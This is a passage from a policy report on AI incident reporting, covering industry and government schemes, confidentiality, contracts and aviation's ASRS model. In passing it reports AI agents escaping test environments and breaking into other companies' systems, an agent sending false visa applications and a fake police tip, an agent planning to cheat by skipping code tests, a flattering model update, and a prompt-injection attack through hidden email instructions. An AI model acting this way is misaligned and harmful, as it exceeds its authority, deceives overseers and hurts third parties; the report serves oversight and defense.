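| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, companies, employees, third parties, governments | A nurse tells the supplier, or the supplier tells a regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Late treatment, sex discrimination, or a hacker changing the rankings |
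| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | The flaw exists; the hospital relies on the tool; a nurse overrules it; a patient dies |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | The supplier may report, or must |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Everyone, only the recipient, or nobody else knows who reported |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Other hospitals get a warning, or the supplier gets an inspection |

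Wei and Heim use "hazard" a little differently from the OECD, to mean a condition of the system itself, which is closer to a flaw.

They then looked at nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their most important finding, on the first dimension, is that systems rarely aim at both learning and accountability, because the two goals require opposite designs. A company will volunteer less about its mistakes to an agency that can fine it. So a government that wants both may need two systems, which is an argument against giving everything to one central agency.

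The industries also show why it helps to collect reports from several kinds of people. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had already filed. Pesticide reporting draws on a wider range of sources: farm workers, poison control centers, doctors, laboratories and several federal agencies. Information about AI harms is probably spread across at least as many kinds of people and organizations.

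Members of the public rarely report problems to a government first. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency, with some telling more than one. Similarly, a job applicant rejected by an employer that uses a language model would be more likely to complain to the employer than to the company that built the model. Whatever arrangement governments choose, the companies closest to users need a way to forward complaints, or most complaints will stop with those companies.

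Some evidence supports mandatory reporting. Manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit an estimated 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. Another study found that when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1%. But the drafting of these laws matters, because some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thief had also taken the encryption key.

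AI regulators can learn only a limited amount from these nine cases, which are all American. Wei and Heim chose industries whose reporting systems were already robust, so the sample provides little evidence about how often new systems fail. They also didn't compare the costs with the benefits.

### Plans that governments could adopt

Several organizations have proposed complete reporting systems. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, argued in 2024 for a hybrid system in which certain organizations would have to report serious incidents, others could report voluntarily, and citizens could report what they saw or suffered. The plan is federated because CSET wanted a common standard across government, industry and non-profits. No US law has adopted the whole plan, but California requires a few developers to report a few kinds of incident and has a portal where the public can report.

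The same year, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization in Washington, proposed that Congress create a voluntary national hub, probably at NIST, where developers and whistleblowers could confidentially report failures, security breaches and dangerous capabilities. Only government agencies would see the sensitive technical details. Congress doesn't seem to have acted on the proposal, although NIST now accepts some voluntary reports. Agencies can set up a reporting channel more quickly without a statute, but a later administration can also close it more quickly.

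In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed that the UK government start by having public bodies report incidents in their own use of AI. Existing regulators would help to find the worst gaps, and the technology ministry would build the capacity to monitor and investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. Ministers can order public bodies to report without a new law, but starting with them would miss most incidents at AI companies. Britain still appears to have no general AI incident reporting system.

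India's plan is similar. In 2025, a government committee suggested a national database that would first take reports from public bodies, with private companies encouraged to join. The aim would be to reduce harm, not to find fault. The government's AI guidelines of November 2025 kept the idea of a national database but don't oblige companies to report, and the database doesn't appear to be running yet.

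Earlier bills in the US Congress would have had NIST set up or explore voluntary reporting, but they lapsed at the end of the last Congress. Two newer bills came two days after OpenAI's disclosure (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, combines incident reporting with risk management and independent audits. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or stop them, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency.

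The two bills could interact badly. Timothy Laseter, a professor of practice at the University of Virginia's business school, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities because they fear that a report would automatically bring punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. An honest report would be less risky for a company if officials had to meet a separate and demanding test before shutting anything down, though the report might still supply the evidence that meets the test.

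The FRONTIER Act would also replace state rules on incident reporting, so developers would have fewer places to file. That would save them work, but California could no longer act as a backup if the federal recipient were slow or poorly staffed. The bill will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

### SAFE, the industry's own exchange

The most detailed proposal from industry is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), from the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia launched the alliance on July 27, 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and the alliance published a draft on August 4. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors to the draft, along with Hugging Face, a recent victim of rogue agents.

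Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes three kinds of event that members would agree to report:

- An AI system accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorization.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized.

Members would also report certain near misses. The draft states, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would still have to report if its agent mistook a real system for a simulation and attacked it.

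These triggers differ from the US agencies' definition of a control incident, which depends on whether anyone instructed the agent. Under SAFE's first trigger, an agent breaking into another company's system seems to count whether it acted on a hacker's orders or unprompted, so a member could file before working out which had happened. But the triggers cover only security, so the hospital tool would fall outside them. The false tip to the Philadelphia police probably would too, because a public tip line is open to anyone.

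For deadlines, members would tell affected organizations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive adds a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data, and notes that the 30-day report is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. If OpenAI had been a member in July, and the deadlines had run from the day it found the link, the result would have been roughly this:

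| Step | Due | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Tell affected organizations | As soon as possible | Told Hugging Face on July 20 |
| Confidential report to SAFE | July 24 | SAFE didn't exist |
| Preliminary public report | August 19 | Made a statement on July 21; published its technical report on August 26 |
| Update on repairs | October 18 | Included a plan of action in the August report |

OpenAI might have met every deadline without changing much, depending on whether its first statement counted as a preliminary report. SAFE might have made more difference in late May, if OpenAI had recognized the first time its agent accessed the internet without authorization as a reportable near miss. Other companies could then have had a warning weeks before the attack.

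SAFE would analyze the reports it receives, look for recurring failures, and recommend controls. The Linux Foundation also mentions reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations that other companies could install. This would be an advantage over a regulator's file, because a company that learned how another firm's agents had escaped could run the same test on its own agents within days.

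Governance would be independent, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". This probably reassures companies, but it also means that nobody with legal powers could force a member to report. If a member ignored the four-day deadline, the others might never find out. SAFE also offers no formal legal protection to those who report. The alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing threat information, and Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". He works for the alliance's founder, and firms that favoured the idea were the most likely to join, so his comment is weak evidence of what other firms think.

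The Open Secure AI Alliance grew from about two dozen organizations to more than 120 in the first week. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists Adobe, Cloudflare, BlackRock, Capital One, Intel and Visa among the members. Amazon joined on the day the draft appeared, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Microsoft and Mistral are also members.

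But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined when the draft came out. Their absence matters more than the 120 names, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents caused the incidents that led to the proposal. Without them, SAFE would receive reports mainly from victims and from companies that deploy agents, and would lack the developers' logs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had stayed out because he worried about people turning open-weight models into weapons, The Stack reports. He called for mandatory safety testing of all models. His objection is to the alliance's support for open models, not to incident reporting. Anthropic might therefore join SAFE if it were separated from the rest of the alliance's program.

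Nvidia handed the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation on September 2, which should help companies that didn't want a chipmaker in charge. The reporting scheme, SAFE, seems to have moved more slowly. The alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still lists it as a current request for comments.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The absent developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in early 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorized access; and model capabilities that cause concern. The agreement focuses on dangers to national security and public safety, including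 biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

SAFE and the Forum's agreement nearly complement each other. The Forum includes the main frontier developers but has no place for a victim like Hugging Face. Hugging Face is part of SAFE, but the developers whose agents attacked it are not. The Forum's agreement covers dangerous capabilities before anything has gone wrong, while SAFE mainly covers events that have already happened. SAFE's draft also includes reports to the public, whereas the Forum's members share information only with each other, so outsiders can't tell how much they share or how fast.

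Amazon and Microsoft belong to both groups, but they probably can't pass warnings between them informally, because a company that receives a competitor's secret under one agreement can't simply repeat it under another. The two groups would need an explicit rule for passing on warnings, which might limit them to the technique an agent used and the control that stopped it.

### The US federal channel

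The Trump administration opposes broad regulation of AI but has become firmer about incidents. On October 4, 2026, the president created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials who coordinate AI policy. A few days later, after Anthropic told the government about the visa applications and the police tip, the group declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. Its head, the intelligence director Jay Clayton, demanded that Anthropic be fully open with everyone affected and the public, and the administration said it would not tolerate late reports, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

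The statement uses the language of a legal duty but probably doesn't create one. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays Axios' reporting, notes that the group named no penalty and no way to monitor compliance. Large developers may comply anyway, since they have many other reasons to stay on good terms with the White House. A small company that didn't report incidents would be harder to pursue.

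The task force first met formally in mid-October and gave Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, the job of working out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published their voluntary practices, which give developers a separate channel to those three agencies. Hoefer points out that the task force is interested in anything that goes wrong with an advanced model, while the agencies' practices concern agents that cross a boundary without instruction. The task force's scope therefore includes jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules.

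A developer could easily have several federal contacts for one event, plus contacts in California and, from January, New York. Michael's process could solve this by becoming a hub for the other agencies, but it would make the problem worse if it just added another recipient. His department also buys AI systems, so developers may worry that a candid report will affect a contract. It would help if reports went first to a body like NIST, which neither fines companies nor relies on their models in combat, and which could then forward urgent cases.

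The government may not rely on self-reporting alone. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, has suggested that independent auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify and enforce compliance. Auditors could find incidents that a company missed or chose not to report, but audits usually come long after the event, so they'd be less useful for fast reporting.

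### Reports that cross borders

An AI agent on an American server can break into a system in Australia or Germany in seconds, but governments have no general arrangement for passing AI incident reports to each other. Many governments would have little to pass on. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information available up to the end of August, so it could have missed confidential channels. At most seven of the countries (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also found clear gaps in cross-border exchange and joint exercises. The conference is Chinese-led, but people from several other countries contributed to the report.

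AI incident reporting could follow the model of nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency runs an international reporting system and generally requires a country to have a national one before it can join. National bodies sort the reports and pass on those that other countries could learn from. Wei and Heim describe similar chains for pesticides, from local to state to national level. Without this filtering, an international office would receive too many reports to read, many of them about harmless incidents. In one hospital study Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported incidents had caused no harm.

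For AI, requiring countries to have a national system before they take part would exclude most of them for years, including some where victims live. A temporary contact point, such as the national cybersecurity team, would be enough to receive warnings. Countries could later build the systems needed to send lessons to others.

In September 2026, after a summit between the US and Chinese presidents, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue between the two countries. Such a channel needs named contacts, an agreed language for messages, and some shared idea of what counts as an incident. Agreeing on what counts could be difficult. Wei and Heim note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report "illegal content" to the government, a category that includes political speech. American developers' reports are mostly about harm and loss of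 control.

The strongest case for such a channel is that it could help in an emergency. If AI agents from an American test broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether this was a state attack. The American government could prevent retaliation by promptly telling them that the agents were out of control. But the officials would have good reason to doubt this message, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The message would be more credible if it came with technical evidence, or if the two sides had already exchanged reports of minor incidents that turned out to be true. So it's worth using the channel for minor incidents, even when neither side urgently needs the information.

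### Who should run the system

Regulators have the strongest powers. They can demand a report, penalize a failure to report and order a repair. Taxpayers usually fund them, but companies trust them less than any other recipient with an embarrassing mistake. Wei and Heim write that regulators also sometimes have a reason not to look for reports, because a rising number of incidents can make them seem to have failed, even if it only means that more people are reporting.

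An industry-run exchange is easier for companies to trust and can employ people who understand the systems. Members' fees can fund it. Its sanctions are weak, since the worst it can usually do is expel a member, which leaves it with even less information. It also has a conflict of interest when the companies that contribute the most money have the most to report. SAFE's independent governance is meant to address this conflict, but its independence will depend as much on its funding as on its charter.

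An independent operator, such as a non-profit or a government body without regulatory powers, partly avoids both problems. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, has this role in aviation. However, neutrality doesn't guarantee participation. NASA also runs a confidential system for reporting close calls on American railroads, and only 23 of about 800 railroad companies had joined it by 2022. That count may understate how much of the industry took part, because it measures companies rather than traffic. Some companies left because they thought the system was ineffective, which suggests that companies want to see results. Independent operators also tend to depend on a single grant or contract, as the near-collapse of the CVE program's funding showed in 2025.

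It is probably best to send mandatory reports of serious incidents to regulators, and voluntary reports of near misses and flaws to an independent operator. A small levy on frontier developers, required by law, could fund the operator. The rate shouldn't depend on how many reports a company files, because then the companies that reported most would pay most. Regulators and the operator would use the same core format, and the operator would regularly send regulators the patterns it finds, with names removed.

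Events that begin as near misses and turn out to be serious are hard to handle. If the operator has to give the report to a regulator, companies will be wary of reporting anything that might become serious. If the operator can't share it, a company could use a voluntary report to keep a serious incident from the authorities. A workable rule would leave the original report with the operator but keep the company's legal duty in force, so the company must file separately with the regulator once the event meets the threshold. The operator would tell the company when that seems to have happened. The rule would let the operator go directly to the authorities only when people are in immediate danger.

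## Sharing report data without exposing people, secrets or dangerous details

Whoever receives an incident report has to decide how much of it to share. This is hard because the details that best explain an incident are often the most sensitive. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information investigators need to determine why an agent failed: logs of its activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used. The logs can include the user's prompts, the agent's browser history and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). Public incident databases rarely contain any of this information.

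In one OpenAI evaluation that Ezell and colleagues cite, an agent's chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. Someone who saw only the finished work could have mistaken the cheating for an honest error. But a log that includes the chain of thought might also contain a user's medical history, the developer's confidential instructions, a working attack method or the name of a military client.

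### Personal data in prompts and logs

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in logs, and the AI Act makes no general exception for incident reports. Article 2(7) of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies EU privacy law to personal data processed in connection with the Act. A company therefore needs a legal ground for keeping a log that contains personal data and for passing it on, and it should share no more than the purpose requires. A legal duty to report can be that ground, but a voluntary report to a public database needs a different one. Health data needs a stronger justification.

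The GDPR also restricts transfers to countries outside the European Economic Area. The sender generally needs either a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately or safeguards such as standard contract clauses. Letting someone there view the data remotely usually counts as a transfer too. If a Dutch hospital sends logs to an American developer, which forwards them to a researcher in a third country, both transfers need a legal basis. It's often easier to analyze the logs in Europe and send only the conclusions.

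Investigators need personal data most when an incident affects some groups more than others. In the example of the hospital tool that underrates chest pain in women, removing each patient's sex from the records would protect privacy a little but also hide the fault.

Removing names protects people less than it seems to. Sidhu and colleagues point to research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even after an organization replaces names with codes or combines records into totals. In one study they cite, researchers identified users in smartwatch health data. An older case involved search records, which are more like prompt logs. In 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches.

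Suppose a hospital treats 60,000 emergency patients a year, or about 164 a day. If half of them, about 82, are women, and their ages are spread evenly over 80 years, about one of the women treated each day is 58. A record that gives the date, sex and exact age therefore points to roughly one person. A record that gives only the sex, month and ten-year age band would match about 300 women. If 5% of them had chest pain, adding that symptom would cut the number to about 15.

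Publishing only totals is safer, but totals can still expose people in small groups. So can systems that let outsiders run queries without seeing the records. Suppose a researcher asks how many women the tool ranked too low in March and gets 41, then asks the same question leaving out women aged 58 and gets 40. The difference shows that the tool ranked one woman of that age too low. The operator can limit the number of queries or add a small random error to each answer. An error of up to five hardly matters in a count of 4,000 but makes a count of three useless, and serious incidents often come in small numbers. Investigators also tend to discover what to ask by reading the records, which a query system doesn't let them do.

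### Trade secrets about models

A detailed account of a failure can reveal to competitors how a company trains its models. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report OpenAI's explanation that several training changes, each of which looked beneficial on its own, may have caused this in combination. Other developers could benefit most from such an explanation because they may be planning similar changes. OpenAI described the changes only in broad terms, such as making better use of user feedback and memory, so competitors could learn which kinds of changes to check but not how OpenAI had made them.

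A regulator may need much more detail. Under Article 74(13) of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a market surveillance authority can see a high-risk system's source code only if it needs the code to check the system against the Act's technical requirements and has already exhausted other tests and documents or found them insufficient. The EU has postponed those requirements, so authorities will probably make little use of this power before December 2027. Authorities can also learn less from an AI model's source code than from that of ordinary software, because much of the model's behavior comes from training.

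Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep what they learn confidential. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this favors companies because authorities may disclose only what is "strictly necessary", a term the Act doesn't define, while a company can often obstruct access just by claiming secrecy. This is one commentator's reading, and Article 78 also states that confidentiality must not hinder effective enforcement. Authorities have had little chance to balance these aims when handling incident reports, but the concern about unsupported secrecy claims is reasonable.

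A better rule would make companies justify each redaction. California and New York already do this for the safety frameworks and transparency reports that developers must publish. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must say, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the full version for five years. The same rule for incident reports would let a regulator check a doubtful redaction against the full version.

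Another option is a secure analysis room, where investigators study the records on the owner's premises or on a locked-down computer, and someone checks what they take away. METR's six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion were similar. A secure room protects secrets well, but only a few people can use it, and other researchers can't easily repeat their work. The owner may also control what is available, as OpenAI did when it set the period that METR could study.

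### Details that would help an attacker

The exact prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is useful to people who fix models and to people who attack them. Often no law forbids publishing it, so restraint depends on contracts, professional custom and concern for public safety. Other developers need the prompt most, because it may also work on their models, and they can't test for that if they are told only that "a user bypassed the safeguards".

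Delayed publication works well when a fix is coming. The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT waited 90 days after telling OpenAI before publishing. But developers may never completely fix an agent's tendency to escape from tests, so a promise to publish "once it's fixed" could mean never publishing. It would be safer to set a date at the start and make the company argue for any extension. Some details should stay secret indefinitely, such as a prompt that produces instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, because no software update would make those instructions harmless.

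The US agencies' October practices are less definite and leave the timing of disclosure to the company. They recommend sharing details of control incidents with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

People can often share the useful lesson from an incident without the dangerous details. For example, after reading METR's public report on the Hugging Face intrusion, other developers could check whether their own isolated agents were able to exchange messages, without knowing the exact commands that OpenAI's agents had used.

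### Classified material

Governments classify information whose release could damage national security. An incident report might reveal which model an intelligence agency was using, or which part of a power grid an AI agent had reached. Officials and investigators with security clearance need these details most, but the engineers repairing the model may need them too, and some won't have clearance.

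The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the AI Act's explanatory introduction, lists classified information among the things authorities should protect. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows more secrecy for federal work. Under Section 5, the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If such a contract barred the developer from telling outsiders about a classified system, California might never learn of an incident involving it.

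An agency can release an unclassified summary, but outsiders can't check it against the classified original. The agency could at least publish the number of incidents it withheld each year, so that readers don't mistake the public total for a complete one. Writing the unclassified report first also helps, because separating secret details from a finished document is slow.

### One report, four audiences

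An invented case shows how these methods fit together. In 2028, a Belgian pharmacy chain uses an AI agent, built on an American company's model, to answer customer emails. One email contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and sends 212 customers' prescriptions to a stranger. Ezell and colleagues describe a real weakness of this type in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where testers used an email to extract a user's sensitive information.

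The table uses tiered access, meaning different audiences see different parts of the same report. An accredited investigator here is an independent expert whom a public body has vetted and bound to confidentiality.

| Field | Public | Other developers | Regulator | Accredited investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Summary | Summary | Full | Full |
| Date and time | Month | Date | Exact | Exact |
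| Pharmacy chain's name | After customers know | After customers know | Yes | Yes |
| Model and version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People affected | About 200 | About 200 | 212 | 212 |
| Customers' prescriptions | No | No | If needed | With codes for names |
| Hidden instructions | Type of attack | Full text, in confidence | Full text | Full text |
| Agent's log and chain of thought | No | Relevant lines, without personal data | On request | In a secure room |
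| Developer's instructions and safeguards | No | Which safeguard failed | On request | In a secure room |
| Cause | Summary | Technical summary | Full | Full |
| Repair and tests of it | Summary | Test results | Full | Full |
| Intelligence about the attacker | No | No | Cleared staff only | Only if cleared |
| **Question they can still answer** | Has this product failed before, and does the company say it's fixed? | Would the same attack work on our agent? | Did the company report on time and tell its customers? | Why did the agent obey, and does the repair address the cause? |

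Other developers lose little they need, because they can try the hidden instructions on their own agents the same day. The public loses more. If the company switched off a safeguard to save money but blamed a rare software fault, readers of the public version couldn't tell. The investigator should therefore be free to publish a conclusion without the company's approval, even when the evidence stays secret.

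A combination of fields can also identify someone. If the chain has one shop in a small village, a neighbor might guess who the patient was from a public record that gave the village and the medicine. Somebody has to check the whole public version before releasing it, not just each field separately.

A shared schema could give every field a default audience, perhaps using the Traffic Light Protocol's labels. If the whole report had a single label, it would have to be strict enough for the most sensitive line, so one dangerous prompt could keep the date and the model's name out of a public database.

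### Confidentiality in the AI laws

California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The table compares California's SB 53 with the RAISE Act as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Public-records requests | Incident reports are exempt | Incident reports are exempt, including copies sent to other government bodies |
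| Who else may receive a report | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion |
| Risks to trade secrets, security and public safety when passing reports on | The state must "strongly consider" them | The office may consider them |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Only staff with a specific need to know | Only authorized staff |
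| Annual report with anonymized totals | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |

Neither list of recipients includes public databases, safety researchers or other developers, so these groups may get only the annual totals from the states. Those totals may contain very little, because only a few companies are large enough to count as frontier developers. If California received one report about a loss of control, many readers could guess which company it concerned, so the state would have to choose between describing the incident usefully and keeping the company anonymous.

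SB 53's exemption seems to cover reports from members of the public too, but it doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own account. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their risk assessments for models used internally. The final law has them send confidential summaries to the state instead.

The EU's approach is more general. Under Recital 167 of the AI Act, everyone who applies the Act should respect confidentiality under EU or national law and protect trade secrets, public security and criminal proceedings, among other things. The recital doesn't mention public requests for documents. Under the EU's general rules on access to documents, EU institutions can withhold a document if releasing it would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favors disclosure. National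 authorities follow their own countries' laws, so the same report could be easier to obtain in one country than in another.

### Publication or confidentiality

The best argument for publication is that people can't protect themselves from an incident they don't know about or hold anyone responsible for it. A cofounder of the security company Mitiga complains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there. Delays of months are hard to defend. He also says that about half of the recent incidents at four major AI companies reached an outside party, though he classified the incidents himself and his company sells security services.

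Publication also lets outsiders check on the regulator. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the consequences of incident reports are unclear and that the public might not have access to them. If a state office did nothing about a serious report, people outside government might not notice. Publication can also bring facts together. After Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI got in touch before either company knew whose agents were responsible.

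The best argument for confidentiality is that the most instructive reports are embarrassing. An engineer might tell a small group of peers that her team ignored an alert because false alarms were common. If she expected her account to appear in a newspaper, she would probably write that "monitoring didn't identify the issue", and other companies would learn nothing from it. Early accounts are also often wrong, and publishing a first guess could damage a blameless supplier. Aviation reporting programs remove identities partly to encourage candor. Companies also worry that a report could be used in court.

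Candor matters most for near misses, since nobody was hurt and the company could easily have stayed silent. The need for candor is a weaker reason for secrecy once an incident has affected people outside the company, who have a strong claim to know what happened to them. The state could publish the basic facts of those incidents by a fixed date, after the company has told the people affected, and keep the candid analysis confidential for longer. For near misses, it could publish only the lessons.

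California's legislature justified secrecy by finding that reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a reason to withhold dangerous details, and to withhold others until the response is over, but not to keep a whole report secret permanently. New York has more freedom to change its approach without new legislation, because its office may consider additional publication requirements, including for information about an incident after it has happened.

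### What contracts block and require

A contract may prevent a company from sharing a report even when the law allows it. A hospital might buy its triage tool from a software company that rents a model from a developer, which runs it on a cloud provider's computers. Each contract can contain a confidentiality clause. The hospital may have agreed not to disclose how the tool performs, and the cloud provider may have promised not to look at its customers' data. If the developer has promised not to keep prompts, the most useful log may not exist.

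The evidence is also often split between organizations. TechRadar's contributor points out that when a company uses a vendor's agent, the vendor has a step-by-step record of the agent's actions, while the company has the access logs for the systems the agent used. Either may need the other's records to establish what happened.

Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that they wanted responsibilities to be clear across vendors and other partners. In practice, a useful contract would:

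- set a deadline for telling the other party about an incident
- require both sides to keep the relevant logs, and say for how long
- allow either side to report to authorities, affected people and a named incident database
- require suppliers further down the chain to accept the same terms

The deadlines need to be short because they add up. If the cloud provider, the developer and the software company each take 72 hours to notify the next company in the chain, the hospital could wait nine days for a warning.

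A private contract generally can't excuse a company from a legal duty to report, but it can prevent a voluntary report. Few laws require anyone to report near misses or most control incidents, so whether they are reported depends heavily on contract terms. Under SB 53, a frontier developer can't use a contract to stop certain employees from telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. This covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that companies hired to evaluate models have no protection from retaliation either.

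That is a serious gap, because outside testers may be the first to see an agent leave its test environment. A developer could close it by including a clause in its testing contracts that allows testers to report incidents. Small testing firms and ordinary customers may lack the bargaining power to demand such a clause, so NIST could publish standard versions, and government agencies could require them when they buy AI systems.

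## How aviation collects reports and learns from them

Aviation collects safety information in several ways. Pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence, aircraft operators have to report accidents, and radar and flight recorders capture events whether or not anyone reports them. Different organizations handle each kind, and the gaps between them contributed to a collision that killed 67 people in January 2025.

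### A pilot's report

Suppose an American airline pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to 11,000 feet instead of the 10,000 the controller assigned her. No other aircraft is nearby, and she corrects the mistake within a minute. She can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington. Another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain a few weeks earlier. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no established way to pass such details to other airlines, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*. The FAA asked NASA to run the new system because the FAA recognized that pilots wouldn't trust the agency that enforces the rules, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from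 the pilots' association AOPA. NASA began running the system on April 15, 1976.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the advisory circular behind the scheme, covers most of what happens to the pilot's report:

1. She fills in a form online or on paper. One part, the identification strip, holds her name and contact details, and the rest describes the event.
2. NASA staff screen the report. If it concerned a crime, they would send it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it concerned an accident, they would send it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. In both cases her name would stay on it.
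3. Staff can contact her with questions. They then stamp the strip with the time and return it to her as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. They delete anything else that could identify her or other people in the report.
5. Analysts code the report, which means tagging it with standard terms for things like the phase of flight and the type of error. Researchers can then search for similar cases in a public database.
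6. If the problem is urgent, such as a misleading chart that other pilots are using, NASA alerts the FAA and other interested parties. It can't order anyone to fix the problem.

Returning the strip gives the pilot proof that she reported and leaves NASA with no name to reveal. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. However, NASA can't ask her any questions after it returns the strip. This would be a bigger drawback for AI incident reporting, where first reports often need updates.

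NASA received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to mid-year figures in the *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from the Air Charter Safety Foundation, an industry body. At that pace, the yearly total would be about 130,000.

### What the FAA waives

The FAA will not use an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action unless it concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA may learn about the pilot's altitude error in another way, for example from the controller. In that case it can still find that she violated the rules, but it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend her certificate if she meets all of these conditions:

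- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an action under 49 U.S.C. § 44709 (the FAA's power to re-examine certificate holders) that discloses a lack of qualification or competency.
- No earlier FAA enforcement action has found that she committed a violation in the five years before the event.
- She proves that she completed a written report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have been aware of it.

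This waiver doesn't apply to air traffic controllers covered by their own reporting program. Even when it does apply, the FAA can still record the violation, so a pilot who has used the waiver once probably can't use it again for five years. The FAA also promises not to suspend a certificate but doesn't mention revoking one.

The words "should have been aware" would be useful in AI laws, where deadlines that start when an incident is discovered favour developers with weak monitoring. If California had used the FAA's wording, OpenAI's deadline after the Hugging Face intrusion might have started before July 20, because it had already received several alerts. Regulators and companies would still argue about what a developer should have noticed.

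### Accidents, airline programs and pooled data

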